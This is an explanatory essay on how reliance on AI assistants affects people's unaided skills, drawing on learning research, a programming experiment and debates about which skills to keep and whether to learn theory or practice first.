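# Keeping unaided human skill while relying on AI assistants: practice-driven and top-down learning

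## What unaided skill is and how people gain and lose it

Unaided skill is what a person can do without an AI assistant. Assisted performance is how fast or how well the same person works with one. Programmers, students and office workers now hand much of their reasoning, writing and coding to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their assisted performance can rise while their unaided skill stays the same or falls. Psychologists have studied how people gain and keep skills since the nineteenth century and know a good deal about the mechanisms, but the evidence on how AI assistants affect those mechanisms is only a few years old.

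*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a novice programmer, labeled P-23, who took part in an experiment in autumn 2025. P-23 had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling app in React, a toolkit for web interfaces that none of the participants had used professionally. P-23 used the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely and produced an app that scored 95% on an automated test. The experimenter then switched the assistant off and deliberately broke the app by deleting the commands in P-23's code that made it wait for the server's reply. A course that a student added now appeared on the screen but vanished when the page reloaded. P-23 had 30 minutes to find and repair the fault, and ran out of time.

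Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 78 students and recent coding-bootcamp graduates to three groups of 26. One group worked without AI, one used it freely, and one had to explain each block of AI-written code in their own words before the code editor would accept it.

| Group | Mean app score | Mean minutes spent building | Repaired the fault without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88 | 18 of 26 |
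| Unrestricted AI | 92.4% | 48 | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89.1% | 65 | 16 of 26 |

The comparison between the first two rows is imperfect. The no-AI group had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so its members probably had less code to search, and they had spent nearly twice as long working in it. Both AI groups finished the whole app, so the gap between them (6 repairs against 16) is more informative. The individual scores also need some caution, because twelve equally weighted pass-or-fail checks can give 92% or 100%, but not 95%.

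### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The result suggests that P-23 failed to acquire debugging skill, because the assistant did the work that would have taught P-23 how the app handled its data. Skill loss is a decline in something the person could once do. The experiment doesn't show that P-23 lost the ability to debug, since the participants were new to React and nobody tested their repair skills beforehand.

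*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) explains how to tell whether using a tool has weakened a person's own skill. If people do worse as soon as the tool is removed, the drop measures how much the tool was contributing, not whether earlier use changed them. To find that out, researchers have to test people later, on new problems and without the tool, and compare them with people who practised another way. Even then, a lower score doesn't establish a loss of skill. Suppose two trainees both start at 40 points on a test. A month later, the one who practised alone scores 70 and the one who practised with AI scores 55. The second trainee is 15 points behind the first, despite having improved by 15 points. Only a comparison with the same person's earlier unaided score can show a decline.

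A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Trattner reviews, comes closer to showing skill loss in experienced doctors. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Using AI may have weakened their skill, but the study doesn't prove this, because other things may have changed in the clinics over the same period.

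Someone who has lost a skill can refresh it, and their earlier learning often speeds relearning. A refresher would waste the time of someone who never had the skill, because they need teaching and a first round of practice.

Programmers can also lose track of how a particular program works, which looks like either of these conditions but may be neither. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, taught a course in which student teams built software at speed. By week seven or eight, one team could not make simple changes without breaking something, and no one on it could explain why they had made certain design decisions. In an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), Storey recalled a student who had generated a team's code with AI and admitted being unable to change it. Storey calls this loss of understanding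 cognitive debt. Willison (2026), an experienced developer, also described getting lost in projects after adding whole AI-written features without reviewing them. Willison may be as good a programmer as ever, and can regain an understanding of those projects by reading the code.

### How a skill forms

Accounts of skill learning usually start with three stages that the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in the 1960s. In the cognitive stage, a learner works from explicit instructions, slowly and with many errors. The associative stage is a transition to the autonomous stage, in which performance is fast and nearly error-free. John Anderson later recast these stages as a shift from declarative to procedural knowledge (Taatgen and Lee, 2003, *Production Compilation*). Declarative knowledge consists of facts and instructions that a person has to recall and interpret. Procedural knowledge consists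 of rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that", which a person can apply without interpreting them.

Taatgen and Lee use the example of adding 1, 2 and 3 to show how recalled facts become part of rules. The learner begins with general rules: recall the sum of the first two numbers, recall the sum of that result and the third number, then give the answer. Each recall takes time and can fail. When two rules are used one after the other, the learner merges them into a new rule that includes the recalled fact. The first merged rule is "to add 1, 2 and some third number, recall the sum of 3 and that number". Merging again produces "to add 1, 2 and 3, answer 6", which needs no recall.

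An earlier version of this theory let the learner merge too much. From the same example, it could produce a single rule for adding any three numbers in one step, which people cannot do even after long experience. Anderson abandoned that version because it lacked evidence and generated faulty rules, some of which sent the computer model into an endless loop. The later version allows each rule at most one recall from memory, so the new rules are narrow. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably learn 1 + 2 + 3 as a unit, but not 9 + 3 + 4, because that sum rarely comes up.

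A learner can get the initial facts from explanations and work down to tasks (top-down learning) or piece them together from attempts at the task (practice-driven learning). Either way, the merging happens as the learner uses those facts. It can also entrench mistakes. In the air traffic control simulation that Taatgen and Lee modelled, a trainee who once lands a DC-10 on the short runway may form the rule "land DC-10s on the short runway", although the weather sometimes forbids it. This is one reason deliberate practice, which targets a specific weakness, includes feedback.

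*C-SMB 2.0*, which models how people learn sequences of key presses, calls the original stages a loose interpretation of everyday observation and of data on aimed movements. But similar stages also appear in mental work. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* summarises a model by Tenison and Anderson, who found that people solving number problems first calculate, later recall the answer, and finally respond to the familiar problem automatically. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* raises the more serious objection that several learning processes can run in parallel. A tennis player may reason about one part of a stroke while refining another and drawing on old badminton habits for a third. The stages are therefore best read as a description of one component of a skill, since a programmer, for example, can write loops without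 thinking and still be a slow beginner at handling network delays.

### How practice changes speed

Repetition brings large gains early and small ones later. The classic formula is the power law of practice:

T = a × N^(-b)

Here T is the time the Nth attempt takes, a is the time the first attempt takes, and b determines how steeply times fall. If a = 60 minutes and b = 0.3, the first attempt takes 60 minutes, the tenth about 30, the hundredth about 15 and the thousandth about 7.5. The time per attempt falls by about 30 minutes over the first nine repetitions but by only about 15 over the next ninety.

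The formula describes averages, and individuals mostly follow a different curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes two earlier analyses. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the participants' times in each of 15 experiments, and a power law fitted better than an exponential curve in every one. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted 17 data sets person by person, and the exponential curve fitted better in most cases. On an exponential curve, each attempt achieves a fixed share of the improvement that remains. Averaging can produce the power law because everybody gets faster early on but only the slow learners are still improving later, so the average levels off more gradually than an exponential curve would.

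Evans and colleagues then added a possible delay at the start of the curve, and this delayed exponential fitted best in a clear majority of tasks. In those tasks, learning began slowly, sped up and then levelled off. Some researchers attribute the slow start to the switch from working out an answer to recalling it. A learner who has improved little after a few attempts may therefore still be in this slow phase. But all of these curves measure speed on tasks that people repeat many times in a laboratory, so they can't be used to forecast how someone will learn to design software.

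### Why good practice sessions can mislead

Speed during practice is also a poor measure of what will remain. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer to new situations. Performance is what we can measure during or right after practice, and it goes up and down for temporary reasons.

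Performance during practice can understate or overstate how much has been learned. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze daily for 17 days. Rats that found no food at the end made many errors and seemed to wander. When the experimenters started feeding one such group on day 11, its errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had received food all along. Those rats had already been learning the maze, though their earlier performance had shown little sign of it. Performance can overstate learning when people repeat the same thing in one sitting. They usually improve quickly but retain less than people who spread the practice out. Baddeley and Longman found the advantage of spreading out practice when they taught British postal workers to type postcodes.

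An assistant widens this gap, because part of the performance no longer comes from the learner. The same distinction also limits what we can conclude from P-23. The repair test came immediately after the building phase, so it measured what participants could do alone that afternoon. The difference between the groups might have been smaller or larger on a test some weeks later.

Learners are bad at noticing any of this. Soderstrom and Bjork review research in which people judged their learning by their performance during practice and came to prefer conditions that taught them less. Infobip, a software company, may have seen something similar among its interns. According to LeadDev, former interns from summer 2025 reported far less technical growth than those from winter 2023 (0.69 points against 2.89), while satisfaction with the programme had been rising. The share of heavy AI users rose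 from zero to 54% between the two cohorts. This is weak evidence, since the interns rated themselves. If the ratings covered growth up to the date of the survey, as the description suggests, the 2023 group had also had about two and a half more years to grow.

Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulty" for a hindrance that slows performance now but improves learning later. His standard example is having to produce an answer or a procedure instead of seeing it presented. Bjork (2016) writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that a difficulty is undesirable if the learner lacks the prior knowledge to overcome it. For example, a beginner who stares at a blank editor for an hour may learn very little.

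The required explanations in Sankaranarayanan's experiment look like a desirable difficulty. A second AI model graded each explanation and sent inadequate ones back with guiding questions, and participants needed 2.4 attempts on average. At first, 72% of them found the requirement annoying or an obstacle. Among those who later repaired the fault, 64% said the requirement was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan concedes that slowing down may have helped participants independently of explaining.

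### What offloading takes away

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to read a rotated image or setting a phone reminder. In debates about AI, the term covers handing any mental work to an outside aid. The effect on skill depends on which part of the work a person hands over.

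A programmer who looks up a function's name in a manual offloads one act of recall, but still has to decide that the function is the right one, fit it into the program and see whether the result runs. An assistant that writes the whole passage of code takes over those steps too. If Taatgen and Lee are right that new routines form by merging rules the learner has just used in sequence, a programmer who only pastes the result never uses the rules that would merge into a routine, however often the task comes up. An established expert who does the same already has the routines but stops exercising them, and they may fade at a rate that depends on the skill.

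Sankaranarayanan, following the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, distinguishes offloading, which is handing over incidental effort such as configuring an editor, from "outsourcing", which is handing over the logic that the learner is supposed to master. Risko and Gilbert's definition is broad enough for both. Novices often cannot tell the two apart, because recognizing that a line of code is mere syntax already takes some knowledge.

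People can still think through a problem while using an assistant. The six people in the unrestricted group who repaired their apps had asked the assistant for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. But six is a small number, and people who ask for explanations may have been better programmers to begin with. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues, in which participants did better with AI help but afterwards showed no detectable loss of skill and no carry-over of learning.

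An AI agent can take over more of a task than a calculator, which people often cite in answer to worries about AI. Gizmodo's report on Risko and Gilbert's work gives a standard example of offloading, an accountant who uses a calculator instead of doing sums mentally. The accountant still has to decide which figures to combine and judge whether the total makes sense. AI coding tools left somewhat similar decisions to the programmer in 2024. Perrone's *AI Coding Tools* describes how they suggested the next few lines and the programmer accepted or rejected them. A programmer can now give an agent a bug report, and the agent finds the faulty code, writes a test that reproduces the bug, patches it, runs the tests and submits the change with a note on what it tried. One request can therefore cover choosing an approach, carrying it out and checking it. The same assistant will then draft the email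 explaining the fix, so the programmer may not practise writing that day either.

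## Deciding which skills to keep

Nobody has time to keep every skill that an assistant can take over. In *Keep the Robots Out of the Gym*, Miessler (2025) offers a simple rule for choosing, "Job vs. Gym". Someone whose job is to move heavy boxes should let a machine lift them, because the goal is to get the boxes moved. The same machine would be useless in a gym, where the goal is to do the lifting yourself.

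In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier restated the rule as "work versus gym" in *Should You Use AI for a Task?*. The memos his public policy students write are gym tasks, because nobody needs them but writing them trains the students to build and criticise arguments. An instruction manual is usually work, since the customer only needs the right words. Schneier applies the rule only to tasks that AI can already do reliably.

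### Where the distinction breaks down

Many tasks are both work and gym. Lambda, a commenter on Schneier's essay, gave debugging as an example. A programmer who finds a bug by thinking about the code also learns how that code works and stays practised at reading it. If an assistant finds the bug, the employer still gets the same repair, but the programmer misses the practice. Lambda thinks pure work is uncommon and pure gym is rare, because people mostly develop as a side effect of trying to get something done.

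Schneier's memos are a mixed case too, since students also need the grade. He gives the work-and-gym speech in every class, but students still use AI, partly because they expect to look bad beside classmates who use it. Miessler has a similar problem because his job consists largely of his gym tasks, which are critical thinking, problem solving and making arguments. He accepts that AI will do many of them, so each week his AI assistant quizzes him on what it did and why. The quiz may show whether he understands the work, but he could pass it without being able to do the work alone.

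Mental exercise also seems to carry over less widely than the comparison with a gym suggests. Lifting weights makes a person stronger for many purposes, but Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is AI making us stupid?* that research on cognitive training has generally found that people improve at the tasks they practise and not much else. They expect offloading to have similarly narrow effects, weakening the particular skills people hand over more than basic abilities such as working memory. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would do wider damage, since schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly. If they are right, writing essays without AI won't maintain a person's debugging skills, and "critical thinking" is too broad to list as a skill to keep.

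### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known argument for keeping a skill that a machine has taken over is more than forty years old. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a human operator stood by. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator gets what is left, which includes watching the system and taking over when it fails.
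2. To take over, the operator needs practised control of the plant and enough knowledge of it to diagnose the fault.
3. Both fade without use. An experienced operator brings the plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
4. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong. At that moment the operator needs more skill than usual.
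5. The first operators of an automated plant once ran it by hand and still draw on that experience. Their successors will not have it. Classroom teaching can't fill the gap, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback.
6. The better the automation, the less often anyone has to step in. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else giving them practice on a simulator.

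Most of this argument carries over to AI assistants, including step 3, on losing skills, and step 5, on failing to acquire them. Step 4 carries over less well because it depends on urgency. A pilot can't pause a flight to relearn a skill, but an analyst whose assistant is down can often finish the report the next day. Bainbridge made a similar exception, preferring automatic shutdown to human takeover where a process is simple and cheap to shut down. A programmer on call for a payment system is closer to a plant operator than the analyst is. Her argument is strongest for skills that someone will need at short notice and could not relearn in time.

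The same paper casts doubt on a more common reason for keeping a skill, checking the machine's work. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. If a computer decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". AI assistants mostly remove the problem of speed, since a programmer can spend an hour reading a patch before using it, but they don't remove the problem of inferior judgement.

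### The case for letting skills go

People have dropped many skills without regret. Hardly anyone can still send Morse code or set type on a hot-metal machine. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, considers most such losses benign. Once spreadsheets added up columns for them, accountants could spend more time on tax strategy. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of longitude in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific problem, but now anyone with GPS can do it without expertise.

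The academic blogger carlolc argues more generally, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, that students who rely on AI for a task it does badly will get bad marks and so have a reason to learn the skill. If AI does the task well, they no longer need the skill and lose nothing by letting it go. On this view, people should offload by default, and anyone who wants to protect a skill has to show why.

The second half of that argument applies to more tasks every year. AI can now solve major open problems in mathematics. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, the researcher Andy Matuschak collected figures showing that by November 2025 the best model scored 92% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level questions, while people with PhDs score about 65% in their own field. Coding agents fix bugs and test their own fixes.

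People who check AI systems may add little or make the results worse. Appiah describes a study in which people and an AI system together did better than either alone at sorting pictures of similar-looking birds, a task where human intuition was good. The AI was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, but they overruled it too often and made the joint results worse. As AI improves, more tasks will probably be like the hotel reviews. Proof-checking software can already verify a formally written proof without a human reader. Even where unaided skill falls, the assisted result may matter more. Appiah compares the colonoscopy doctors' decline of six percentage points with pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection rates by roughly 20%.

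A person can judge work without producing it. carlolc points to football coaches who were mediocre players and to editors who could never write a novel. Writing proofs is one way to learn to judge them, but a student could also learn by judging many proofs and having a teacher correct any wrong judgments.

The case for delegating to AI is strong, and it is probably right for a lot of office work. Anand, who blogs about AI and expertise, observes that a bad marketing email or a weak first draft does limited damage. He advises people to delegate such work and learn to do what AI does badly, such as choosing which problem to solve.

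The weak point is the choice between "good" and "bad". If an assistant makes 98 of every 100 database changes correctly, its user has almost no reason to practise, but the other two could destroy data. This is Bainbridge's problem again, and it affects any task where failures are rare but serious. carlolc makes exceptions for emergencies and for skills best learned early, but regards both as narrow.

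The argument also depends on someone noticing bad work. Schneier can spot a memo that reads well but makes no sense, and he credits this to years of practice at writing. He finds that his students take polished prose as a sign of good ideas. That is only one teacher's impression, but if it holds more widely, the people who most need a skill will have trouble noticing that they lack it. carlolc concedes that a student whose teacher marks leniently may find out only after leaving university.

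### Whether directing AI takes the same skill

Scott Young, who writes about learning, argues that getting good at working with AI is largely the same as getting good at the work itself. Someone who wants to direct a coding assistant well should start by writing programs by hand, because programmers develop a mental model of what code does and a taste for good code that way.

Young's main example is long division, which carlolc and Appiah both list among the skills nobody should regret losing. Young rarely uses it, but he thinks practising it at school gave him an understanding of what division is, which he draws on whenever he uses a calculator. If so, an adult can safely forget the procedure, but a child who never learned it may lack that understanding.

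Young's evidence is thin. In the 1980s, some education researchers proposed giving children calculators in place of years of mental arithmetic. Young takes the survival of arithmetic in nearly every elementary curriculum as confirmation that they were wrong, but schools could also have kept teaching it out of habit. He explicitly limits his claim about directing AI to the period before AI can do nearly everything people can.

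### Which reasons survive better AI

Of the reasons to keep a skill, catching an AI's plain mistakes is the most likely to stop applying, so a skill kept only for that purpose will probably lose value. When GPT-4 translated programs from JavaScript to Python, Matuschak had to know both languages to catch its errors. He calls this "a parochial state of affairs", because a right answer existed and a smarter model could have found it.

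People will still have to judge whether a result is what they wanted. Matuschak notes that in software design, urban planning or public policy, people often work out what they want by doing the task. A town council that asks for a plan for its high street may only discover from the third draft that it cares more about shade than parking. An AI can't reason its way to a preference the council hasn't formed yet. But it may reduce how much technical skill the council needs, because it can show the council many drafts and ask which it likes. AI may also take over some decisions about the direction of research. Plus Magazine (2026) reported that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

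Better AI does not help people when they can't use it. The service may be down, an exam may forbid it, or a client may not allow confidential papers to leave the building. But a group needs only a few people who can do the work without it. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS, and Appiah argues that a few proficient sailors may be enough for a fleet. Before people on a team drop a skill because a few others can cover for them, the team should check who still has it, and a freelancer may have nobody to ask for help.

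In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, proposes some "non-negotiable" skills, including verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information, because people must be able to account for their actions. This reason has little to do with the quality of the AI, since a manager who dismisses an employee based on an AI-written assessment still has to explain the decision. It supports keeping a basic level of skill in areas where a person answers to others, but the manager wouldn't need to do the analysis faster or better than the AI.

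Some people also value understanding for its own sake. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reported that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The signatories accept that AI can solve such problems, but they worry that it can now deliver answers without the understanding of a subject and the ability to ask new questions that people used to gain from years of training.

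*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example of what an attempt can teach. At about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. The gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking the gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a row in which every number is *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*). He didn't prove the theorem, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

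Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, nevertheless declined to sign. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, lean towards seeking understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Nguyen goes further in Proofs and Prompts and calls understanding in some sense a luxury, since mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand. Despite both objections, people who want to understand still have a reason to work proofs out themselves, however good AI becomes, because a proof by someone else, human or machine, doesn't give them that experience. But this reason applies only to people who care about the subject, and few people care that much about every skill in their job.

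### Comparing the hours

A rough calculation can turn these reasons into a decision. List specific skills, such as "find the cause of a failing test" instead of "programming", and estimate four numbers for each:

- *K*: the hours of extra practice a year needed to keep the skill
- *R*: the hours needed to relearn it after dropping it
- *p*: the chance, in any one year, of having to use it without AI
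- *E*: the yearly cost, in hours, of AI errors that the person would have caught with the skill and will miss without it

Keeping the skill is worthwhile if

*K* < *p* × *R* + *E*

The next two cases are invented examples for a working programmer and do not yet count missed errors. Regular expressions are compact patterns for searching text. For example, `\d{4}` matches four digits in a row.

| Skill | Hours a year to keep (*K*) | Hours to relearn (*R*) | Chance of need (*p*) | Expected relearning (*p* × *R*) |
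|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-expression syntax | 6 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 hours |
| Debugging | 40 | 200 | 30% | 60 hours |

The programmer should stop practising the syntax, because keeping it up takes 6 hours a year and relearning it would take 4, even if the need were certain. Only missed errors could change this conclusion. Suppose that once every ten years a faulty pattern deletes the wrong customer records and the repair takes 50 hours. That adds an average of 5 hours a year, which brings the expected time for letting the skill lapse to 6.2 hours, slightly more than keeping it up takes. Testing each pattern on a few sample records before using it would probably take less time than keeping up the syntax.

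Debugging is worth keeping even if the programmer would never miss an error, because the expected relearning takes 60 hours and keeping the skill takes only 40. But the result depends heavily on *p*. The break-even point is a 20% chance, and few people could say with confidence whether their own chance is 20% or 30%. If more dependable assistants lowered it to 10%, expected relearning would drop to 20 hours, and debugging would be worth keeping only if missed errors would waste more than 20 hours a year. Since *p* and *E* may both fall as AI improves, it makes sense to redo the estimates every year.

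The formula applies only if the programmer has time to relearn. Two hundred hours is five full working weeks, and a hospital whose booking system has failed cannot wait that long. For such a job, the calculation should also include the harm done by the delay, which is how it accounts for Bainbridge's argument. If that harm is equivalent to 300 hours of work, even a 10% chance of needing the skill adds 30 hours to the 20 for relearning. The total is then 50 hours, and debugging is again worth keeping.

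Pleasure and understanding reduce *K*. If the programmer would happily spend 25 of the 40 hours on debugging puzzles anyway, only 15 count toward *K*. Practice that adds no time to the job doesn't count either, but if the programmer debugs by hand at work when an assistant would have been quicker, the extra time does.

*E* is the hardest number to estimate, because people don't notice the errors they miss. One way to estimate it is to ask a more skilled colleague to review twenty pieces of AI work that the programmer has already approved and count only the errors that the automatic tests missed but better debugging skill would have caught.

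The calculation is different for a beginner, who has no skill to keep yet. The beginner has to put in the hours of first learning only once, and can weigh them against all the years in which the skill might be useful and whatever else it helps them learn. If Young is right about long division, a beginner might reasonably learn a skill that an expert could reasonably let fade.

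## Theory first or practice first when learning something new

Beginners deciding where to start with a new skill are often advised to learn "top-down" or "bottom-up", but people define these terms so differently that one person's top-down can be close to another's bottom-up.

### Two choices behind the words

In cognitive science, the "top" is explicit knowledge (facts and rules that a person can state) and the "bottom" is skill. Anderson's account is top-down because the learner starts from instructions and turns them into routines through use. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun and colleagues built a bottom-up computer model. It first learned to steer through a minefield by practice, and only later developed explicit knowledge. Its behaviour matched that of human learners in some respects.

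People who teach AI programming usually mean something else by "top-down". The teachers of fast.ai, an online course on neural networks, write in *Getting started* that they teach "top down", beginning with complete, useful solutions to real problems and gradually working down to the foundations. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, similarly recommends taking on concrete projects and learning "on demand" rather than "bottom up breadth wise", in a tweet quoted by moloxiao (2025). For Leo Gao, an AI researcher, top-down learning means using something complicated until it misbehaves, then opening it up to see why. All three have the learner use something before studying its theory, which is closer to what Sun calls bottom-up.

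The confusion comes from running two choices together. One is whether to start with the complete task or with its parts (whole-task-first or prerequisite-first). The other is whether to start with an explanation or an attempt (top-down or practice-driven). A person learning Spanish could combine them in four ways:

| | Explanation first (top-down) | Attempt first (practice-driven) |
|---|---|---|
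| **Whole-task-first** | Study an annotated restaurant conversation, then hold one | Try to order a meal, then find out what went wrong |
| **Prerequisite-first** | Read a table of verb endings, then do exercises | Guess the endings from sample sentences, then check the rule |

Practitioners such as Gao mostly argue about the table's rows, while the best-known experiments compare its columns. So evidence that explanations help beginners doesn't show that beginners should master every component before trying anything useful.

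### The whole task or its parts

Gao favours starting with the whole task mainly because it motivates learners. Someone who is already using a tool has a reason to find out why it fails in odd cases, and can use each answer to build something better. Someone who starts with the "atoms" of a subject may take many steps before making anything useful and lose interest on the way. The fast.ai teachers borrow a comparison with baseball from the education professor David Perkins, who says children should know what a game is before they practise batting. Gao admits that learning the prerequisites first has one big advantage, which is a much more complete understanding.

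Justin Skycak, who writes about learning mathematics and is helping to build a machine learning course, thinks missing prerequisites will eventually stop the learner. His rule in *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education* is to plan by working back from the goal, but start learning with the prerequisites. His example is backpropagation, the method for working out how a small change to each adjustable number in a neural network would change the network's error. A learner who starts from the formula will ask what the curly "d" means, then why the derivatives are multiplied together, then how to find a derivative at all. According to Skycak, these questions produce a list of topics that amounts to a bad calculus course, because a learner who doesn't know calculus can't see which topics are missing. The learner keeps getting stuck on those topics while working back up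 to the formula, and most people in that position give up.

Skycak's evidence is mostly his own teaching. He mentions a pupil who won the $250,000 first prize in a national science competition, but one outstanding pupil is weak evidence for a method, and Skycak has a course to promote. His argument about invisible gaps is still good, because it relies only on the fact that beginners can't check a syllabus for a subject they don't know.

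Skycak attributes much of the disagreement with fast.ai to people having different goals. Some want to complete an ordinary project with existing software, while his students want to read research papers and adapt the methods. One of his readers, a self-taught programmer who had dropped out of high school, started with fast.ai and did fine on simple projects, but found that understanding the models took mathematics. The reader went back to algebra, worked up through calculus and statistics, and concluded that people need both approaches. Skycak agreed, comparing the first to exploring a field and the second to committing to it.

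Karpathy has made a milder case for projects since his tweet. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recommended alternating them with the broad introductory courses that schools teach with the promise "trust me, you'll need this later".

### Nanda's compromise

Neel Nanda leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and works in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. In advice last updated in September 2025, he tells newcomers to the field to spend at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, learning the bare minimum, and then to learn by doing research. He suggests they start with throwaway projects of one to five days and move on after a few weeks to sprints of one or two weeks.

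Nanda's argument rests partly on the speed of feedback. A newcomer finds out within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs, but may wait months to find out whether a research idea was good. He therefore advises people to practise running experiments first and borrow their early ideas from published papers or a mentor. A project also shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter. He thinks people with an academic background often lose months to reading papers before they write any code.

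The month of basics is a substantial concession to the prerequisite-first side. It includes linear algebra and building a small language model from scratch, and Nanda assumes that readers can already program in Python. The time to spend on prerequisites depends on how many the learner lacks, and a month would not have been nearly enough for Skycak's reader, who had to start from algebra.

Nanda wants learners to use language models heavily, but his advice on coding differs for learning and for research. When learners work through tutorials, he tells them to use an assistant only in a browser, as a tutor, and never to copy and paste its code. With an unfamiliar library, he says they should try to write the code themselves and ask for help when stuck. Once they are doing research, he thinks it is a mistake not to use AI for much of their coding. If AI wrote most of the code for an important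 experiment, he suggests rewriting it by hand before publishing to catch bugs.

This advice is useful, but its goal is slightly different from unaided skill. In a footnote, Nanda accepts that learners may need plenty of AI help to code the standard techniques, as long as they can correctly explain how each one works. A person could meet that standard and still be unable to write the code alone. Anyone who wants the unaided skill would need to keep practicing until they can write the code themselves, starting from an empty file.

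### Explanations help beginners most

Experiments on whether to begin with an explanation go back to a time when most teachers favoured practice. In 1959 a professor of mathematics education wrote that the best way to teach problem solving was to give children lots of problems. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes how the psychologist John Sweller and others came to doubt this. Beginners who got only practice problems tended to fall back on trial and error. Those who first studied worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions, often used more efficient methods.

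In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments on learning algebra. Matuschak, in his notes on the paper, reports that students who had studied worked examples later solved similar problems in about half the time taken by students who had spent the same time solving problems, and made a fifth as many errors. But the advantage disappeared when the test problems differed even slightly from the examples. A student who has studied how to solve *a*(*x* + *b*) = *c* for *x* might solve *p*(*x* + *q*) = *r* quickly but be no better than anyone else at solving (*x* + *b*)/*a* = *c*.

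The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few things at once. A beginner facing an unfamiliar equation compares it with the goal, looks for a step that would bring the two closer, and repeats. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe this search as a heavy load on inexperienced problem solvers. A worked example removes the search, which can get beginners to the answer without leaving them enough attention to notice the pattern in the steps.

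Worked examples can also fail because of poor layout. In a geometry experiment that Atkinson and colleagues review, Tarmizi and Sweller gave one group six pairs of problems with the first of each pair already solved, while the other group had to solve them all. The examples gave no advantage, and the group that had solved everything was faster on the final test. The examples made students switch between a diagram and a separate block of text. When the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram, the examples helped. A programmer who reads an assistant's explanation in one window and the code in another may have the same trouble, though this is a guess based on the geometry result. Asking the assistant to put its explanation in comments beside the relevant lines is an easy precaution.

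The benefit also wears off as people learn more. Teaching methods that help beginners can later become useless or even harmful, which Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named the expertise reversal effect. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* gives the example of adding a long written explanation to an equation, which did not help advanced mathematics students who could understand the equation by itself. Reading what they already know takes up attention they could spend on something new.

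Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants in a meta-analysis summarised in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with strong support, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with weak support, by about 0.43. If test scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support would score higher than about 69% of beginners with weak support, and the average advanced student with weak support would score higher than about 67% of those with strong support. These are fairly large differences for a choice of teaching method.

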